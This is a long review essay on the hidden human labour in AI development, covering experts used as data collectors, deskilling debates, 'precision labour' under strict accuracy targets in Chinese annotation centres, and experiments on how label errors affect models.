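An ASHA's work is harder to classify than either nurse's. Her incentives are a form of pay, but when she receives a fee for one visit and nothing for the next, it is hard to tell which hours cover her wage.

Marx's arithmetic also depends on his labour theory of value, which most economists today reject. The 2022 recommendation to keep track of the hours nurses and farmers put into a model doesn't depend on that theory.

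It is less clear what "accounting for" those hours would involve. It could mean paying for them, crediting the experts by name, or recording in the dataset's documentation who did what. A hospital could do one of these without the others, for example by paying the nurse for her ninth hour but leaving her out of any description of the model. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan also refer to surplus labour "in" the models. This could suggest that experts should have a claim on a model's later earnings, like a songwriter's royalties, but the abstract doesn't propose one.

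### Lost skill or unused skill

The paper's main claim is that AI development in low-resource areas "deskills" local experts. The idea goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that managers take the planning of work away from the people who carry it out. Managers study how a skilled worker does a job, break it into small steps and write instructions for each. They can then give most of the steps to people with less training, who cost less and are easier to replace. A machinist who once used a drawing to work out how to cut a part might end up loading metal into a machine that runs a program someone else wrote. The book gave rise to labour process theory, which studies how employers turn the working time they pay for into effort and profit.

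*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which brings this theory to research on how people use computers, stresses the effect on workers' bargaining power. Before mechanisation, owners relied on craft knowledge that managers lacked, so skilled workers were hard to replace. Once machines set the pace and defined the tasks, workers became interchangeable and collective action became much less effective. The paper argues that employers still use technology to formalise and take over what workers know. It also accepts the objection of Braverman's critics that technology does not deskill work steadily or inevitably. For instance, the machinist's employer now needs a programmer.

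An experienced farmer who photographs leaves to a fixed protocol fits Braverman's account in one respect, because someone else planned the work. But Braverman was describing the decline of whole occupations, and a radiologist who labels scans on Friday afternoons can still diagnose patients as well as before on Monday. To show that AI projects have caused something similar to that decline, researchers would need evidence that experts had become worse at their work, that newcomers were learning less, or that employers had filled experts' posts with cheaper staff. Interviews with developers about collecting datasets can't provide that evidence.

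The evidence for unused skill is much stronger. The developers wanted experts to do standard tasks, though these experts could have helped decide what the tasks should be. The work still uses some of their expertise, since labelling a scan correctly requires a radiologist's training. But if the radiologist thinks the label "tumour" covers two conditions that need different treatment, the project doesn't use that opinion.

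McLellan and Eyre, in *Rethinking rigor, knowledge hierarchies, and deskilled data collectors*, describe a close parallel in agricultural research. Scientists design household surveys from far away and recruit supposedly unskilled field officers to conduct them. McLellan and Eyre call this deskilling because the protocols are designed to limit how much skill the officers need. They argue that deskilling devalues the officers' work and harms the quality of the data and the analysis. If they are right, some of the developers who responded to poor data with tighter control may have made the data worse.

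People can eventually lose skills they don't use. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport worries about programmers who supervise AI agents instead of writing code. His example is Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, who runs five copies of it at once and checks their work. A programmer who did nothing else for ten years might well forget how to write a difficult program. Farmers and nurses could face a similar risk if a finished model made their daily judgements for them. A study of how developers collect their data could not detect this loss of skill, because it would result from using AI.

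Later writers on AI have generally adopted the weaker meaning. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) describes deskilling as engaging experts in ways that ignore or devalue the breadth and depth of their knowledge. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's finding holds under that definition but remains unproven under Braverman's.

### Experts in machine-learning papers

In an early version of their review, *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023), Díaz and Smith examined 96 papers to see whether the pattern in Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's interviews also appeared in published research. In 25 papers, experts annotated data or were the subjects of recordings. In just two, an expert helped decide what the system should do or how the algorithm should perform.

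The fuller review covers 112 papers and sorts the experts' contributions by role. One paper can count more than once. Experts supplied training or testing data 52 times and acted as informants, who explain or confirm facts when asked, 32 times. They were consultants, with more to say about the problem as a whole, 18 times, and took an active part in design four times. Only 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase of development.

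Some of the experts did no deliberate work for the model. In one project, researchers recorded where medical experts looked while they examined images, then used the recordings to test whether software could find the same important regions. A project on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, demanded more of clinicians, asking them to make decisions in simulated cases by drawing on their own experience instead of following written guidelines. Díaz and Smith take this as a sign that developers know textbook knowledge is not enough, even though they usually collect experts' knowledge in isolation from the colleagues and routines that experts rely on.

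Díaz and Smith found no explicit criteria for expertise in 51 of the 112 papers, and in 29 of those they couldn't work out a definition from the rest of the paper either. One study called its participants, three graduate students and an undergraduate, experts in biology. Papers that did give criteria usually relied on a qualification or profession. That standard could exclude a farmer who had worked the same fields for thirty years but include an undergraduate, which may help explain why developers in low-resource settings overlooked what field workers knew.

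Most of the experts in the review belonged to professions with fairly good pay and status, yet developers used them mainly as sources of data. This practice is therefore not confined to poor countries or badly paid workers, although the burden on the expert differs. A dermatologist who dislikes a project, for example, can usually decline the next one.

Díaz and Smith's review is a limited measure of practice. They searched for English-language papers with words such as "domain expert" in the title, and they call the result a snapshot. Some researchers may have consulted experts at length without writing about it. But a title search should favour papers by researchers who take experts seriously, which makes the thin descriptions more striking. The papers also rarely mentioned pay or other compensation, so the review can't show how many experts worked for nothing.

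In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 52 requesters, the people who buy data work, and found that many similarly overlooked workers' expertise and had naive ideas of what workers could do. Rothschild and colleagues treat the people who collect and annotate data as domain experts because nobody knows the dataset more intimately. On that view, developers partly create the distinction between field experts and ordinary annotators.

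### Making experts co-creators

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan propose that developers enrol domain experts as "full-range technical experts" who help create both datasets and models. In the crop disease project, farmers would then help choose which diseases the model should detect, decide what to do with doubtful photographs, and judge whether the finished tool was useful in the field. Díaz and Smith similarly recommend borrowing from community-based participatory research, in which researchers and the people a project affects set its goals together.

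Experts can catch mistakes that developers would probably miss. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes VetBot, a chatbot about animal health. When users asked in Tamil about lambs, it returned treatments for goats, because the word for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat, *aadu*. Experts spotted the error. VetBot and two similar systems, ASHABot and CataractBot, draw their answers from verified information that domain experts maintain.

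The experts continue to work after such a system goes into use. If a health worker asks something that the verified collection doesn't cover, the software forwards the question to a local expert on WhatsApp. This gives experts real influence over the answers and may protect patients from invented ones, but it also gives the experts a standing duty to reply. The arrangement resembles the ghost work that Gray and Suri describe, in which people handle the cases that software can't.

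Closer involvement can also be tiring. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who helped a team build a chatbot based on a large language model. Many found the work rewarding, and some wanted a more direct role, such as editing the evaluation criteria live instead of on paper. They also asked for more guidance and more time to reflect. But much of the work was typing practice conversations into a simulator, which they found repetitive and eventually exhausting. Some stayed interested by choosing harder scenarios. One suggested speaking instead of typing, to make it feel more like talking to a person.

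The same experts had reservations about how the team might reuse their contributions and about a chatbot that could imitate their job, though most were confident that it could not reproduce everything they did. Inviting experts to co-create does not remove the conflict of interest that Sarkar describes, in which they help to automate their own work. Inviting them to contribute more may even worsen it, because experts who explain their reasoning give away more than experts who only supply labels.

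How far developers involve experts probably depends on whether the experts can refuse. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024) draws on four years of fieldwork at a large multinational fashion company, where AI developers needed the knowledge of colleagues they had no formal authority over. It compares two projects to explain when the developers obtained this expertise and when they did not. A health worker whose supervisor has already agreed to a project has much less power to withhold what she knows.

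Some researchers doubt that data scientists push experts aside. The newsletter post *Are data scientists erasing domain experts…* recommends a paper by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman that suggests they do not, but adds that the answer depends on what "domain experts" and "erasing" mean. This is compatible with Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's findings, because a project may need its experts at every stage and still treat them as data collectors. The experts' continuing work on VetBot suggests that they were needed throughout, while the dismissive remarks of the 68 developers suggest that experts can still be treated as data collectors.

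Low status can also be self-reinforcing. A review in Big Data & Society (2026) examines AI in American social work, home health care and school teaching, three occupations whose skills employers have long undervalued, partly because most of the workers are women. It describes "AI Failure Loops", in which developers misunderstand what the workers know, leave them out of design and put managers' needs first. Employers then force the workers to use the resulting tools, which further erodes recognition of their expertise. If that is right, developers will find it hardest to see the need for co-creators in the occupations that most need them.

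Co-creation takes more of an expert's time than data collection alone, because it adds meetings about categories and tests. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* reports an estimate that preparing and collecting data already takes around 80% of the effort. If a hospital asked its nurse to help design the model, again without raising her pay, it would show more respect for her judgement but take a second unpaid hour from her. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's recommendations to make experts co-creators and to account for their extra labour therefore depend on each other, because co-creation will increase that labour unless somebody accounts for it.

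## Precision labour and the work of meeting accuracy targets

The developers whom Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed tried to get better data by watching, rewarding and punishing the people who collected it. Clients of annotation firms have a simpler method. They set an accuracy rate and refuse any work that falls below it. The idea of precision labour comes from research on what annotators do to reach that rate.

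Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "precision labour" in a short conference paper, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*. They defined it as the hidden work of erasing "the messy, ambiguous, and uncertain aspects of technology production" so that technology looks objective, truthful and productive, and added that this work can be unnecessary, arbitrary and harmful to workers. In a fuller account written with Milagros Miceli, *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) called the labour excessive as well as hidden, and wrote of reconciling ambiguity instead of erasing it.

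"Reconcile" is the better word because an annotator can't erase the doubt in a mumbled command, but she can bring her label into line with somebody else's. "Excessive" is harder to apply, because it implies that less work would have been enough. An observer who sees an annotator check a label four times can't tell whether this is precision labour without knowing how good the label needed to be.

### Nine months among AI trainers

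Zhang, Haimson and Thomas originally planned, in *The Labor of Training Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to follow about 40 AI trainers and ask how they found meaning in a new profession. They also planned to examine a Chinese government scheme to build data centres in the poorer west of the country for the internet platforms of the richer east. Accuracy emerged as a dominant theme only when they sorted their notes and interviews by subject, which makes it less likely that they had gone looking for it. They may have been looking for harms, however, because the plan already listed low wages, strict surveillance and subordination to machines among the trainers' problems.

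The fieldwork lasted nine months, between January 2023 and January 2024. It was multi-sited, following the subject through several places. Ben Zefeng Zhang, the first author, worked as an AI trainer in annotation centres, sat in on team meetings, had lunch with colleagues, took certificate courses and exams, and attended industry events. Much of the evidence in the 2024 paper comes from nine weeks Zhang spent as an intern in one centre. The paper also draws on 16 formal interviews with trainers and more than 150 pages of field notes and online material.

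This method suits hidden work because an intern at the next desk can see a colleague go through the same batch for the third time, while the finished dataset contains only the last version of each label.

### From annotator to client

The client gives its data to an intermediary, which passes the task to a service provider. The provider employs annotators, reviewers, quality inspectors and managers. Zhang and colleagues adapted their description of the next steps from one company's flowchart, a type used across China.

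An annotator labels the data and submits it to a reviewer. If the reviewer finds several errors, or thinks the accuracy rate is below the threshold, they return the data to the annotator for revision. Once the reviewer is satisfied, a quality inspector checks the accuracy again. Work that passes both checks goes to inspection staff appointed by the client, who sometimes run algorithms on the data to see whether a model trained on it performs well enough. If the work fails at this stage, the client either returns it to the provider or treats the project as a failure.

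An annotator may therefore get the same batch back several times, from people with different views of what is wrong with it. Reviewers also risk a complaint from the inspector if they pass a doubtful label, so it is safer for them to send it back. *MuChin* (2024), a dataset of everyday Chinese descriptions of music, had this kind of pressure in its procedure. Inspectors scored 20% of each annotator's descriptions, and administrators could then check a sample of the inspectors' work.

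The workflow that Zhang and colleagues describe sends rejected data back to the annotator who labelled it, but rejection doesn't always create more work for the same person. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that relies on human judgements of video, researchers inspected 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to a different annotator if more than 10% of the inspected judgements were wrong. Somebody still had to repeat the work, but the first annotator didn't have to keep guessing what would satisfy the inspector.

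### One number for several kinds of accuracy

Accuracy means something different in each kind of task. For a transcript, it might mean writing down the words the speaker used. An outline of a pedestrian is accurate if it follows the edge of the body closely, and a rating of a chatbot's answer may have no correct value. Zhang and colleagues found that, despite these differences, workers across projects understood accuracy as one overall percentage, which clients usually required to be above 95%. They call this "unifying accuracy".

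Zimo, who had worked as both an annotator and a reviewer, said that accuracy "means meeting clients' requirements", which might be 98% on one project and 99% on another. This definition doesn't require the labels to be true, so a centre that works by it produces performative accuracy.

The percentage also depends on what the checker counts. Suppose an annotator labels 100 street scenes, each with 20 objects, and gets 20 of the 2,000 objects wrong, each in a different scene. Her accuracy is 99% if the checker counts correct objects, but 80% if the checker counts scenes without errors. The checker also has to decide whether a box that is slightly too wide is a mistake, and whether it is as serious as failing to label a child. The accuracy rate alone doesn't show how these questions were settled.

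Very high accuracy targets make most sense where the answers are clear. CGTN's *Meet young workers powering China's artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that most industries require 99.9% accuracy, but gives no source for the figure. Its examples of errors to avoid are labelling a left eye as a right eye, or a liver as a lung. A trained person who did either would usually agree that it was a mistake.

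The same kind of control can reward people for misreporting their opinions. For *CMHG* (2025), a dataset of headlines in China's minority languages, several annotators scored how well each headline matched its article, with 4 or more counting as a match. An annotator earned 0.25 yuan for agreeing with the majority on whether the headline matched, and another 0.25 yuan if the score was also within 1.5 points of the average. Suppose the other annotators give a headline 5. An annotator who thinks it deserves a 3 will earn nothing for that score, and the researchers will discard it. If she gives the headline a 4 instead, she will earn the full 0.50 yuan.

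The researchers had good reason for this rule, because without an answer key, agreement is one of the few signs that an annotator has read the article and is not clicking at random. But the rule also rewards careful annotators for predicting one another's answers, so the finished dataset shows more agreement than there really was.

### Labelling an unclear voice clip

A different study, Di Wu's *Good for tech* (2023), best describes this prediction in practice. It examines an annotation programme run by a Chinese organisation of disabled people, which Wu calls ENABLE. The client, "AITech", makes voice-controlled home devices. One of ENABLE's teams, made up mostly of wheelchair users, sorts recordings of people talking to these devices. Team members identify the "wake word" that switches the device on, estimate the speaker's age or gender and rate how clear the speech is. They receive these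 clips because the speech in them is accented, unclear or confusing.

In one such clip, the speaker says the wake word very fast. Wenbo, an annotator, told Wu that he might find it clear, but if the quality checker found it unclear, "then it's not OK". He said there was no real standard because everyone's ears are different. The checker examined a sample of each set, and the annotators had to rework the whole set if the sample's accuracy was below 98%.

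Listening more carefully may not help an annotator meet a 98% accuracy target. In a set of 1,000 clips, 950 might be easy and 50 could reasonably be rated either way. If she gets all the easy clips right and agrees with the checker on half of the others, the 25 disagreements reduce her accuracy to 97.5% and the set fails, although she hasn't made a careless mistake. To pass, she has to match the checker on at least 30 of the 50 uncertain clips. Because those clips have no clearly correct rating, she can do this reliably only by learning the checker's habits.

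Spot checks make the problem worse. If the checker draws 100 clips at random from a large set and rejects the set for more than two disagreements, a set that is exactly 98% accurate will fail about one time in three, and one that is 99% accurate will fail about 8% of the time. Annotators who want to avoid rework therefore have to aim well above the official target.

In this example, the annotator does ordinary annotation when she listens to the clip and decides what she heard. The extra labour begins when she then tries to work out what the checker will accept. She may replay the clip, ask a colleague or try to remember how the checker rated a similar one last week. If the set fails, she goes through all 1,000 clips again, including those she had already labelled correctly. The fast wake word will be labelled "unclear" in the dataset, with no record that people disagreed about it.

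Wu found that ENABLE's annotators trained themselves to listen like the checker, regardless of what they themselves heard. Meihui, another member of the team, said the hardest part was having to listen mechanically to something that is "meant to be a living thing".

The rules also changed, often every week, because AITech kept revising its algorithms. A correct label could become wrong within days, so annotators who remembered earlier rules were better at guessing how to interpret new ones. ENABLE's director was proud that the annotators understood AITech's developers better than the checkers did, since the checkers tended to leave sooner.

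Written requests can be equally hard to interpret. A blind colleague at ENABLE might have to classify a Chinese phrase roughly translated as "you say you like me huh". Without the speaker's tone or any punctuation, it could be a question about what someone said, a demand for affection or a challenge. Blind annotators listen to such phrases through screen-reading software, but Kai, who is sighted, found them just as "brain burning". The difficulty comes from missing context, because the system cuts the phrase out of a conversation and turns it into text before anyone labels it.

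Wu treats this guesswork as expertise. A smart speaker needs to respond consistently to a wake word spoken quickly, even if no rule is uniquely correct, and people who can apply the same rule thousands of times make the product better. ENABLE's annotators also met the developers every week, and the developers often changed the product in response to patterns the annotators had noticed. On this account, some of the labour that Zhang and colleagues call excessive may be skilled work that employers fail to recognise.

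### What the targets cost workers

Zhang and colleagues report that centres enforced accuracy through payment deductions, suspensions and mandatory unpaid retraining. Trainers also often had to complete training before starting a project, and this could be excessive. Workers lose income as well as time during retraining, because they can't earn anything from new tasks.

The way annotators are paid makes rejected work expensive for them. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025), the largest study of the Chinese industry, found that technology companies with their own annotation centres paid a monthly salary of 1,500 yuan (about $209) plus a bonus based on output. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reports that annotators in rural Qingjian earn between 4,000 and 5,000 yuan a month. These figures come from different workplaces, but if they are typical of the same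 kind of job, around two thirds of an annotator's income depends on the bonus. An annotator who spends a day correcting an old batch would then lose most of that day's pay, unless the employer also pays for corrections.

Some projects add explicit penalties. *MuChin* rewarded annotators whose work consistently passed inspection and penalised those with low pass rates, to encourage diligence. *MuChin* acknowledges that describing music involves subjective judgement. An annotator could therefore lose money for having unusual taste as well as for being lazy.

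Trainers at the centres worked in factory-like settings, but managers also used the performance scores and game-like incentives common on gig platforms. According to Zhang and colleagues, trainers had neither the social benefits and protection of traditional factory jobs nor the flexibility of gig work. The researchers also found that these incentives and punishments often did more harm than good. They did not compare centres with and without penalties, so they can't say how much accuracy a centre would lose by dropping them.

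Workers also begin to defer to machines, which is a less obvious harm. Zhang and colleagues found that software output influenced trainers' decisions, and that people at the centres often regarded the software as a possible judge of the correct answer. They have a reason to do this, because the client may test the finished data with an algorithm. Suppose the software transcribes a clip as "turn on the light", but the annotator hears "turn on the night light". If she expects the client's algorithm to make the same mistake, it is safest to accept the shorter version. The next model is then trained on an error she had noticed, and she has less reason to trust her own hearing next time.

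Zhang and colleagues also describe harm to trainers' physical and mental health. Trainers had to change how they thought, keep their frustration to themselves and cope with an unstable income. The harm is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the trainers' health with that of similar workers who had lower targets, so they can't separate the effect of accuracy targets from that of low pay or long hours at a screen.

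This strain is different from the effects of disturbing material. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Annotating with care for care* describes an annotator who became physically sick from the voices in her tasks. She learned that few other tasks were available and eventually had to take low-paid leave. A lower accuracy target would not have helped her much. Constant corrections, however, can exhaust an annotator even when the recordings are harmless, such as people asking about the weather.

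### What the concept adds

Zhang and colleagues drew on feminist research on work, including that of the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who used "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983) to describe how employees manage their feelings to produce the display that a job requires. A flight attendant, for example, has to stay cheerful with a rude passenger. In both emotional and precision labour, an employer requires a convincing performance and takes little account of the effort behind it. Annotators, however, hide doubt about a recording rather than irritation with a person in front of them, and whoever they hide it from may see only a percentage. They can do both kinds of labour at once, as when they suppress their frustration at a checker's decision.

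The idea that annotators defer to people above them is older. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, draws on fieldwork at two companies that label images. The researchers found that hierarchy and the client's priorities influenced the labels more than annotators' personal views, which much of the earlier research had blamed for biased labels. Miceli and Posada later described task instructions as a tool for imposing clients' worldviews on datasets. They also discussed the role of preset labels, accuracy scores and platforms that don't let workers give feedback.

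Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance that Zhang and colleagues cite, had already treated accuracy as something that people construct.

Precision labour combines these two ideas. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang were mainly interested in who decides what a picture shows. Zhang and colleagues also ask how much work it takes to make thousands of labels agree with that decision, and who loses time, money or health in the process. They add software to the authorities that annotators must obey. They claim that the concept is useful beyond AI training because other technical work also involves arbitrary standards, but all their evidence comes from AI training, so other researchers would need to test the claim.

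The conclusions for clients and developers are fairly general. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues called on researchers to examine whether technical accuracy deserves its authority and whether its pursuit is reasonable and sustainable. They also called for more reflection and timely intervention. The 2025 paper ends with recommendations and alternative approaches meant to give workers more agency and improve their well-being. Zhang, Haimson and Thomas had originally planned a more hands-on approach, with workshops in three communities where trainers would help design technology to address problems such as isolation and the difficulty of changing careers.

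### Other annotators in China

One ethnography can't show how common something is, particularly in an occupation as large as AI training. The 2023 plan quotes a forecast that China would need 2 million AI trainers by the end of 2022. Other evidence can show which findings are likely to hold elsewhere.

Some AI data work has high accuracy targets. An industry source in the South China Morning Post's *AI promises jobs revolution but first it needs old-fashioned manual labour* said that some financial orders require 99% accuracy. ENABLE had to reach 98%, and Sama's targets in East Africa are similar.

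The workplaces vary much more than nine weeks in one centre can show. Between July 2019 and January 2024, Wu, Muldoon and Xia visited 11 sites and interviewed 192 people, including 102 annotators, team leaders and supervisors. Some sites were bases that worked for only one technology company and usually had 50 to 100 workers. Others were "data labelling factories" with 500 to 1,000 workers and many clients, or smaller firms that acted as brokers.

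One company that Wu, Muldoon and Xia studied reported that its own bases achieved 97% to 98% accuracy, well above that of most outside firms it hired. The researchers attribute the high quality of such bases to frequent communication with a single client. The company supplied the figure itself and may have given its bases different tasks from those it gave contractors. Still, the result suggests that quick answers to questions, and not only the threat of punishment, can help annotators reach a high target.

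The Chinese state also helps set standards. Its rules on generative AI, which came into force in August 2023, about halfway through Zhang's fieldwork, require companies to write clear annotation guidelines, train annotators and ensure that annotated data is accurate. A Chinese client may therefore demand accuracy partly to satisfy a regulator. American companies face no comparable national rules for annotation, according to Wu, Muldoon and Xia, so Zhang and colleagues' account of why clients insist on accuracy may need adjusting for the United States.

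How badly a target affects workers depends partly on whether they can leave. Wu, Muldoon and Xia found three main groups of annotators in China: middle-aged women, disabled people and interns from vocational schools. *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (2023), a report by the news site Rest of World, describes students who had to label data to graduate and whose schools sometimes took a share of their earnings. One of them, Lucy, spent four months at an annotation centre in Shandong province during her third year. A student in her position can't easily quit when a batch comes back for the third time. Zhang was also an intern, but could leave without losing a diploma.

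Women in Qingjian have a different reason to stay. Sixth Tone reports that annotation is one of the best-paid jobs available there, although it pays less than half of the 10,000 yuan a month that a worker might earn in Hangzhou. The job may harm these women in the ways Zhang and colleagues describe and still be better than their alternatives.

*Visibility, Concealment, and Adaptation* (Zheng and Zhang, 2024), a Chinese study, compared posts about annotation on the social network Weibo with interviews with annotators. The posts portrayed the occupation positively, but the interviewees described online assembly lines, control by algorithms and a hierarchy among workers. Some responded by learning new skills or leaving the platforms. The interviews are independent evidence for the style of management that Zhang and colleagues observed. A second Chinese study, *Worker Agency in the Framework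 of Digital Labor* (Xia and Wu, 2025), found that annotators varied widely in how insecure their work was and how much they could do about it, which is a reason not to assume that every centre is like Zhang's.

ENABLE provides the most useful comparison because its workers faced a strict target under much better conditions. It negotiated fixed salaries and weekly goals for the whole team, so workers who needed more time did not lose pay. Wu reports that the team met its targets without anyone having to work overtime. Sighted and blind annotators worked in pairs on the same data and compared answers, which improved their chances of passing inspection.

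These arrangements did not remove every problem. When wheelchair users took longer bathroom breaks, a checker asked why the system had recorded them as inactive for more than 30 minutes. Chunlin, a blind annotator with over two years' experience, had seen non-disabled colleagues promoted in less than a year. The next job up was arbitrator, and AITech had never made the arbitrators' software accessible to blind people.

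Wu calls ENABLE an exception among Chinese annotation programmes, so it is weak evidence of how most annotators live. But comparing it with Zhang's centre helps separate two effects that occurred together there. Workers in both places learned to put somebody else's judgement before their own, which suggests that the target and the checking cause this. ENABLE's workers did not lose income each time a set was returned, which suggests that financial insecurity comes from how an employer pays and could be reduced without changing the target.

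The client's perspective is still missing. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan heard only from developers, and the formal interviews in the 2024 paper were all with trainers. Trainers can describe what it takes to raise accuracy from 95% to 98%, but they can rarely tell what the client gains from the increase.

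## Whether the accuracy targets are necessary

Whether clients could manage with less accuracy than they demand depends on how wrong labels affect the finished model. Experiments with label errors provide part of the answer, but they can't show who should pay for the extra checking. A target that improves a model can still place an unfair burden on the people who meet it.

### What wrong labels do to a model

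Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, made an influential case for taking data quality seriously. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 the United States, and 14 East and West Africa. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data compounds into later failures, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The consequences included abandoned projects and harm to the people the systems were supposed to help.

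These results show that bad data causes serious problems, but they provide much less evidence about annotators' accuracy rates. The most common trigger, which 54.7% of practitioners reported, was messy physical conditions that the training data did not reflect. Next came developers' lack of field expertise (43.4%), conflicting rewards for developers and their partners (32.1%) and poor documentation (20.8%). A higher accuracy target would fix few of these problems. Some models for detecting eye disease were trained on images that were too clean, and they failed when real images had specks of dust. In a wildlife project, patrollers rejected a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers then learned that most past attacks were missing from their data.

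The percentages are shares of practitioners, based on their own accounts, so they are not failure rates for AI projects. They also describe an earlier period, before chatbots became a mass product, when 74% of the practitioners interviewed had to collect data from scratch.

Experiments provide more direct evidence. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines a training method in which software rewards a language model when its answer to a problem matches a stored one. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned almost as well when every stored answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones.

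They also tested mistakes people had really made. They took 600 examples from a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

This is good evidence against careless labelling, but 62% of those examples were wrong, and annotation firms argue with clients over the last two or three percent. In the mathematics experiments, making 10% of the answers wrong lowered accuracy by about 1.5%. If the loss were proportional, going from 97% to 98% correct labels would raise accuracy by around 0.15%. Nobody has shown that the loss is proportional when so few labels are wrong, and a gain that small could still matter in a car or a hospital.

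### Errors in the test

Developers also use labelled data to test finished models, and a wrong label in the test data can make a good model look worse than it is. If an annotator overlooks a distant cyclist, the test counts a model's correct detection of that cyclist as an error.

For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four image collections widely used for such tests, with at least 11 people judging what each object was. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, partly because the researchers included areas that the original annotators had marked to be ignored. One model's score on KITTI fell from 78.5 to 27.3. The ranking of models stayed largely the same across the four collections, but on KITTI the model in fourth place moved to first. A developer can therefore often use flawed labels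 to choose the better of two models, but not to find out how many cyclists a model will miss.

Most of the errors were omissions. In Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, the researchers found 5,249 missing objects, 2,385 badly placed boxes and only 85 objects with the wrong name. If a checker looks only at existing labels, a batch could score 99% and still omit many pedestrians. But whether an omission is a mistake depends on what the model is for. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that most people clearly recognised, the number missing from KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961.

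Even their own procedure missed 3.8% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI, according to expert reviewers. So an annotation firm's reported 98% accuracy on street scenes probably doesn't mean that its annotators found 98% of the visible objects.

### How much error a model can tolerate

Other experiments suggest that models can learn well from data with far more errors than annotation clients accept. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write short programs and deliberately gave it some wrong rewards. With up to 20% of rewards wrong, its average score stayed within one percentage point of the score of a model trained without errors. Because the experiment was small, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

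So much error can be harmless because, on average, it weakens the learning signal without reversing it. The training software compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the model more likely to repeat the better ones. Suppose an error reverses all the scores for a problem with probability *p*, making the model more likely to repeat the worst attempts instead. The average learning signal is then (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, times its normal strength. At 20% error it is 60% as strong but still favours the better attempts, and at 50% it disappears.

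The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. The model's best score was 0.900 with no errors. It fell to 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for 10% of the problems, and to 0.854 when they reversed 10% of the test results one by one. They ran the one-by-one version only twice, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Their errors also changed each time the model processed a problem, whereas a wrong label in a dataset stays wrong. Zhu and Kang criticise earlier research on similar grounds. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a tougher test, in which the researchers permanently replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject they tested, models trained with up to 30% of the answers replaced performed close to those trained on clean data.

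An error rate can be misleading because it counts near misses and random mistakes equally. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) describes a model for detecting signs of epilepsy in recordings of the brain's magnetic field. Refining the annotations changed the labels of 37% of the segments, but the retrained model was no better. Yet when the researchers corrupted labels at random, performance dropped sharply once more than 10% were wrong. They concluded that many of the original errors were near misses that closely resembled real signs of epilepsy.

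The value of precise outlines also depends on the task. *Semantic segmentation with coarse annotations* (2025) compares models trained on careful outlines with models trained on rough ones. On Cityscapes, rough outlines reduced the share of pixels that one model classified correctly from 87.4% to 84.8%, but they reduced the share of object boundaries it found from 65.1% to 46.8%. On PanNuke, a collection of microscope images of cell nuclei, the share of boundaries found fell from 51.2% to 6.3%. Rough outlines could be good enough for a developer who needs to know roughly where the road is, but not for one who measures the shape of cells.

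None of these experiments compares 97% with 98% accuracy in a commercial project. Researchers often simulate mistakes by changing labels at random because, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out, they have a poor understanding of how real annotation errors arise. The evidence therefore doesn't support abolishing strict targets, but it counts against applying the same percentage to every task without testing the benefit.

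### Items with no single right answer

Some labels can't be made more accurate, because competent people disagree about them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It criticises what it calls the "noisy sensor" fallacy, which treats disagreement between annotators as an error to be corrected. The usual correction is a majority vote. If seven annotators find a joke harmless and three find it insulting, the dataset records "harmless", even if the three are the only ones who belong to the group it mocks.

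The choice of annotators can change the results. Munir and colleagues describe "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the people, or jury, whose views a model should represent. Changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. For a task like this, a 98% accuracy rate measures how well an annotator predicts the chosen jury's decisions.

They also found that the threat of non-payment leads annotators to suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. They call this "performative alignment". It matches what researchers observed in Chinese annotation centres, and suggests that performative accuracy isn't unique to China.

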